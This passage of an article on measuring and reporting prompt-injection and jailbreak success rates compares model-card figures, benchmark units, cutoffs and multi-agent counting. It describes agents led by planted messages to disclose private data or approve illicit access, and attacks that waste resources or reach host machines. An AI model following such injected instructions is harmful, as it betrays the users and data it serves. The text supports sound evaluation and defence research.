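A report must also state the route of the attack, because the failure rate can depend on it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the injected text arrived directly in the chat and higher ones when it arrived through tools and external content.

### One model at 20% and at 27%

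Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The passage of the Opus 5 card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) can be compared with the Astra card because both include GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Success within 15 attempts | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
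| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

The rates for Sol differ by 7 points even though the number of attempts is the same. The companies may have used different selections of attacks, model settings or safeguards. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had collected by April 2026 and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It also notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. Chance could contribute too, because OpenAI averages the rate over "behaviors", the harmful actions that the attacks try to cause. With 50 behaviors, for example, the standard error of a 27% rate could be as high as 6 points.

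Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore aren't strictly comparable, but Sol can serve as a rough common reference. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's in one table, and Astra's is just under a third of Sol's in the other. Multiplying Opus 5's rate by the ratio of the two Sol figures gives 2.7%, still well below 8.5%. Opus 5 is thus probably harder to attack than Astra on this benchmark, provided that whatever raised Sol's rate would have raised Opus 5's in about the same proportion. A single run of both models under the same conditions would be much better evidence.

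Other figures match only by coincidence. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, an attack success rate of 0.21%. Schneier on Security reports a rate of 0.2% for Opus 5 on one attempt in the Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI's test used attacks from its own automated attacker and the benchmark used Gray Swan's collection, so the similar rates don't show which model is safer.

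Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes adaptive attacks, which automatically revise a malicious email according to the agent's responses, and argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Adaptive attacks represent a determined attacker more realistically. But the attack then differs from one model to the next, and rates from a later version of the attacker aren't comparable with earlier ones.

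### The public definition

The formula in the OECD catalogue entry divides by all attempts, but the entry doesn't define an attempt or specify whether the model must have been right before the attack. Read literally, the formula covers the 17.8% for Opus 4.6 but not the 78.6%, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. It would also exclude the 80% that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured when it repeated its agent-hijacking attacks. A report that follows the OECD formula therefore still has to state what unit it counts.

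The entry defines success just as loosely, as making a model "misclassify or generate incorrect outputs", and elsewhere mentions harmful, biased or unintended outputs. An agent usually does harm through its actions rather than its text, and an action can be partly complete.

### When an agent goes halfway

Google counts an injection as successful if the agent carries out the instruction in the email and discloses sensitive information without authorisation. It counts the injection as a failure if the agent only summarises the email, as the user asked. An agent might also find the information and draft a message without sending it, and the rate can change considerably depending on whether this counts as a success.

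In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where OpenAI had planted messages urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access.

| Stage | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the board | at least 97.5% | at least 97.5% |
| Engaged with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the instructions | 52% | 0% |

The rate for Astra is 27% if engagement counts as success, but 0% if only obedience does. The last row is the closest measure of harm, but the middle row shows how often the agent was in a position to follow the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so none of the figures estimates how often it would happen in ordinary use.

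### Turning damage into yes or no

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested agents that answer questions about company databases. They measured the damage on a scale and then set a cutoff for success, which differed with the attacker's goal:

- An attack that hijacks the agent succeeds if it has any unauthorised effect.
- An attack that misleads the agent succeeds if the reported figure is within 10% of the attacker's target.
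- An attack that wastes resources succeeds if the task uses more than five times its normal amount of text or time.

The researchers wrote 25 attacks for each of 14 techniques. One technique leads the agent into unproductive analysis, and the table shows the share of its attacks that reached each multiple of the normal cost.

| Agent | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
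| DeepAnalyze | 100% | 68% | 40% | 8% |
| LAMBDA | 96% | 48% | 40% | 20% |

DeepAnalyze looks more vulnerable than LAMBDA at a cutoff of five, the two are level at ten, and LAMBDA looks more vulnerable at twenty. Each attack changes the rate by 4 percentage points, so the gap at twenty is only three attacks. But the fall from 100% to 8% for one agent is far too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their findings don't depend on a single cutoff holds for the broad result that these two are the most exposed of the four open-source agents, but not for the order between them.

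Hijacking attacks show a similar reversal. Wang and colleagues graded each of 150 attacks per agent by how far its effect spread.

| Smallest effect that counts | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Affects one response | 24.0% | 40.7% |
| Lasts for the session | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| Reaches the agent's own container | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Reaches the host machine or network | 9.3% | 0% |

DB-GPT runs code in an isolated container, and no attack escaped it. DB-GPT is the more vulnerable of the two by the published success rate, which uses the first row of the table. Someone who is mainly worried about damage to the host machine would still choose DB-GPT. Readers who have the full table can apply the cutoff that fits their own risk.

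In misleading attacks, the target has to be further from the true figure than the cutoff allows, or a correct answer will count as a successful attack. For example, if the cutoff is 10% and the attacker wants the agent to report revenue of 105 when the true figure is 100, an agent that correctly reports 100 is within 10% of the target.

The measurements behind a cutoff must also be available for every system. Wang and colleagues define success through severity measures, but two commercial services didn't expose the records needed to calculate them. The paper still reports success rates for those services, without the severity measures. For one of the resource attacks, the rate is 80% on the Databricks service and at most 56% on the open-source agents. Success on Databricks must have been judged from other evidence, so the two rates may not measure the same event.

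### An agent that does nothing

An agent that ignores every email can't follow instructions injected into one, but it's useless as an email assistant. A report should therefore give the utility under attack, which is the share of users' tasks that the agent still completes correctly while someone is attacking it.

Misleading attacks succeeded against DataInterpreter only 4% of the time on average, compared with 23% to 71% for the other three open-source agents. But DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database and answered 0, which was so far from the attacker's target that the attack counted as a failure. Its low rate therefore reflects its unreliability more than its security.

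One remedy is to count only tasks that the agent completes correctly without an attack, as the conditional success rate does for images. The report should then state how many tasks are left. It should still give utility under attack, because an attack can succeed without disturbing the user's task. For example, an agent may produce a perfect summary and also forward the email to the attacker. The most informative record is a table with four counts, one for each combination of attack outcome (succeeded or failed) and task outcome (completed or not).

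### Per agent, per message or per run

Systems in which several agents exchange messages add another choice of unit. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of such systems, 44 of which mainly evaluate that security. Thirteen of the 44 calculate an attack success rate in their own evaluation, but they use different units and different conditions for success, so two rates of 60% may refer to different events.

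Suppose a researcher runs a system of five agents 100 times and plants a malicious instruction each time. The agents exchange 2,000 messages in total.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message passes on the instruction | 120 | 2,000 messages | 6% |
| An agent follows it | 90 | 500 agents | 18% |
| At least one agent in a run follows it | 60 | 100 runs | 60% |
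| A run ends in the harmful action | 20 | 100 runs | 20% |

Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the rate's name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate, and stating which event counts as a success. If a paper makes claims about how an attack spreads, they also want separate rates for the attack's stages. In the example, 80 runs end without harm, but in 40 of them at least one agent followed the instruction. The 20% rate alone doesn't distinguish these from the 40 in which no agent did.

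The number of agents also matters, but only 18 of the 44 works report it exactly. If each agent independently follows the instruction with probability 0.18, at least one does so in 63% of runs with five agents and 86% with ten. The larger system therefore seems weaker, even though its individual agents are no more likely to follow the instruction.

A report that gives a rate for a group of agents also needs to give the rate for a single agent, to show whether the vulnerability comes from using a group. Yang and colleagues found 21 works on attacks that would also make sense against a single agent, but only six of them made this comparison.

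### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful:

- *Conceptual coherence.* It makes sense to compare the two estimands, given the claim that the researcher wants to support.
- *Measurement validity.* Each measured rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

Comparing a rate based on 392 responses with one based on a single response fails the first condition, that the estimands match. Even when they do match, a comparison fails the second condition if the judge misclassifies the two systems' responses at different rates.

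Besides the number of tries, Chouldechova and colleagues name two choices that change the quantity being estimated. The first is whether an attack uses one text for all requests or a separate one for each. The second is whether researchers measure success on the requests they used to develop the attack or on new ones. Picking the best attack after seeing the results inflates its rate on the development requests. If 36 attack texts each work half the time and a researcher tries all of them on 100 requests, the best will score about 61% by luck if their results are independent. On new requests, the same text would score about 50%.

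The usual labels don't reliably show which rate a paper is reporting. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack text works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best text. In the experiment with 36 variants on Mistral-7B, the first rate was 100% and the second was 81%.

Using the same procedure for both systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison of their attack success rates. If a developer has trained a new model on the test's prompts, the same test measures different things in the old and new models. A fair test of a system in English and French needs different prompts in each language, but the same definition of harm.

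Four recommendations follow from the two conditions:

1. Define what the rate is supposed to measure.
2. Choose estimands whose comparison would support the intended claim.
3. Check that answering the test requests really would count as harmful under that definition.
4. Report the judge's errors for each target system and each attack method, and correct for them where they differ substantially.

### How this differs from the advice of 2019

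The checklist of Carlini and colleagues overlaps with these recommendations. It also begins with a precise threat model, and it includes reporting clean accuracy, all attack settings and a curve of success against budget. But Carlini and colleagues designed it to expose defences that don't work, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues want to know when two rates can be compared.

Ranking models and estimating the danger they pose call for different choices of attack. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to adapt the attack to each defence, so two defences will face different attacks. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' approach, the resulting rates can still be compared if the estimand is the same for both, such as the success rate of an expert who knows the defence and has a week to break it. In practice, researchers cannot match expertise and effort as exactly as they can match the number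 of responses. A developer who wants both a ranking and an estimate of danger should therefore run a fixed test and an adaptive one, and report the results separately.

Chouldechova and colleagues state a sufficient condition for comparing two rates, while Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. The checklist is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a curve reaches 100%, whereas judging whether a measurement is valid requires deciding what "harmful" ought to mean.

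A third difference concerns what to publish. Carlini and colleagues ask for source code, the trained model and a single command that runs the defence. They mention an earlier project whose researchers took five times as long to rebuild other people's defences as to test them. But companies are unlikely to release their commercial models, and publishing working jailbreaks helps attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that errors are often impossible to correct afterwards unless researchers have kept detailed logs. This suggests a less demanding alternative, which is to publish the verdict for every request and attempt. Readers could then recalculate most of the rates discussed here without seeing the attacks. Wang and colleagues go further and release their attacks, judging scripts and full transcripts for the open-source agents.

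Adapting attacks takes expert time, and it takes computing time to run weaker baselines with as many tries as the attack. Stating a definition takes little work, but it commits the researchers to a standard that others can dispute. Measuring the judge's errors is probably the most expensive step. At the price per response in the StrongREJECT study, labelling 100 responses for each of 17 attacks on eight models would cost about $25,000. In a smaller study, researchers could label only responses from the attacks and systems they want to rank.

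### What to report

| Item | Classifier | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Policy or scoring guide, cutoff, and the stage of an action that counts |
| Cases | Images, or pairs of image and target; how chosen | Requests, scenarios, messages, agents or runs; how chosen and checked |
| Exclusions | Clean errors, images of the target class | Harmless requests, invalid responses, failed runs |
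| Attacker | Knowledge of the model and defence; surrogate, if any | The same, plus fixed or adaptive attacks and the route of an injection |
| Budget | Distance, steps, restarts, queries | Attempts, turns of conversation, computing time |
| Combining tries | Average, any-of-K or all-of-K over targets, views or attacks | The same, over responses, prompts or settings |
| System | Model version, preprocessing, transformations | Model version, system prompt, temperature, tools, safeguards |
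| Baseline | Random changes of the same size | Unaltered requests with the same number of tries; a single agent, for groups |
| Judge | Source of the true labels | Error rates for each system and attack |
| Usefulness | Clean accuracy, harmless inputs rejected | Tasks completed with and without an attack |
| Precision | Counts and an interval | Counts and an interval that allows for repeated or related cases |
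| Records | Code, model, result for each image | Code where safe, verdict for each case and attempt |

A paper can put most of these items in an appendix, as long as the sentence with the headline rate states the unit, the budget and the system.

Take the claim "our attack reaches 90%". With invented details, a version that another team could reproduce might read as follows.

> We tested the attack on 200 harmful requests, drawn at random from a published list of 1,000. Two people had checked that answering each one would break the developer's usage policy. We had developed the attack on other requests. The target was version 2.1 of the model at a temperature of 0.7, with no system prompt and the product's filters off. The attacker saw only the model's responses and made 20 attempts per request, revising the prompt after each refusal. A request counts as a success if the judge scored at least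 one response above 0.5 using the attached scoring guide and a person confirmed that the response was harmful. The attack succeeded on 180 of the 200 requests (90%, 95% interval 85–93%). On average, 22% of single attempts succeeded. When we sent each request unaltered 20 times, 70 requests (35%) succeeded, with the same judge and the same human check. The supplement contains the code, the list of requests and the verdict on every response.

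The headline figure is still 90%, but readers now know that a single attempt usually fails and that plain repetition would have reached 35%. They also know that the figure was measured without the product's filters, so it doesn't describe the product as sold. Human reviewers checked only the apparent successes and would not have caught any that were missed, so the true any-of-20 rate may be somewhat higher.

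A second team can also judge whether its replication has failed. If it draws 200 new requests from the same list and follows the same procedure, chance alone could put its result between about 84% and 96%.
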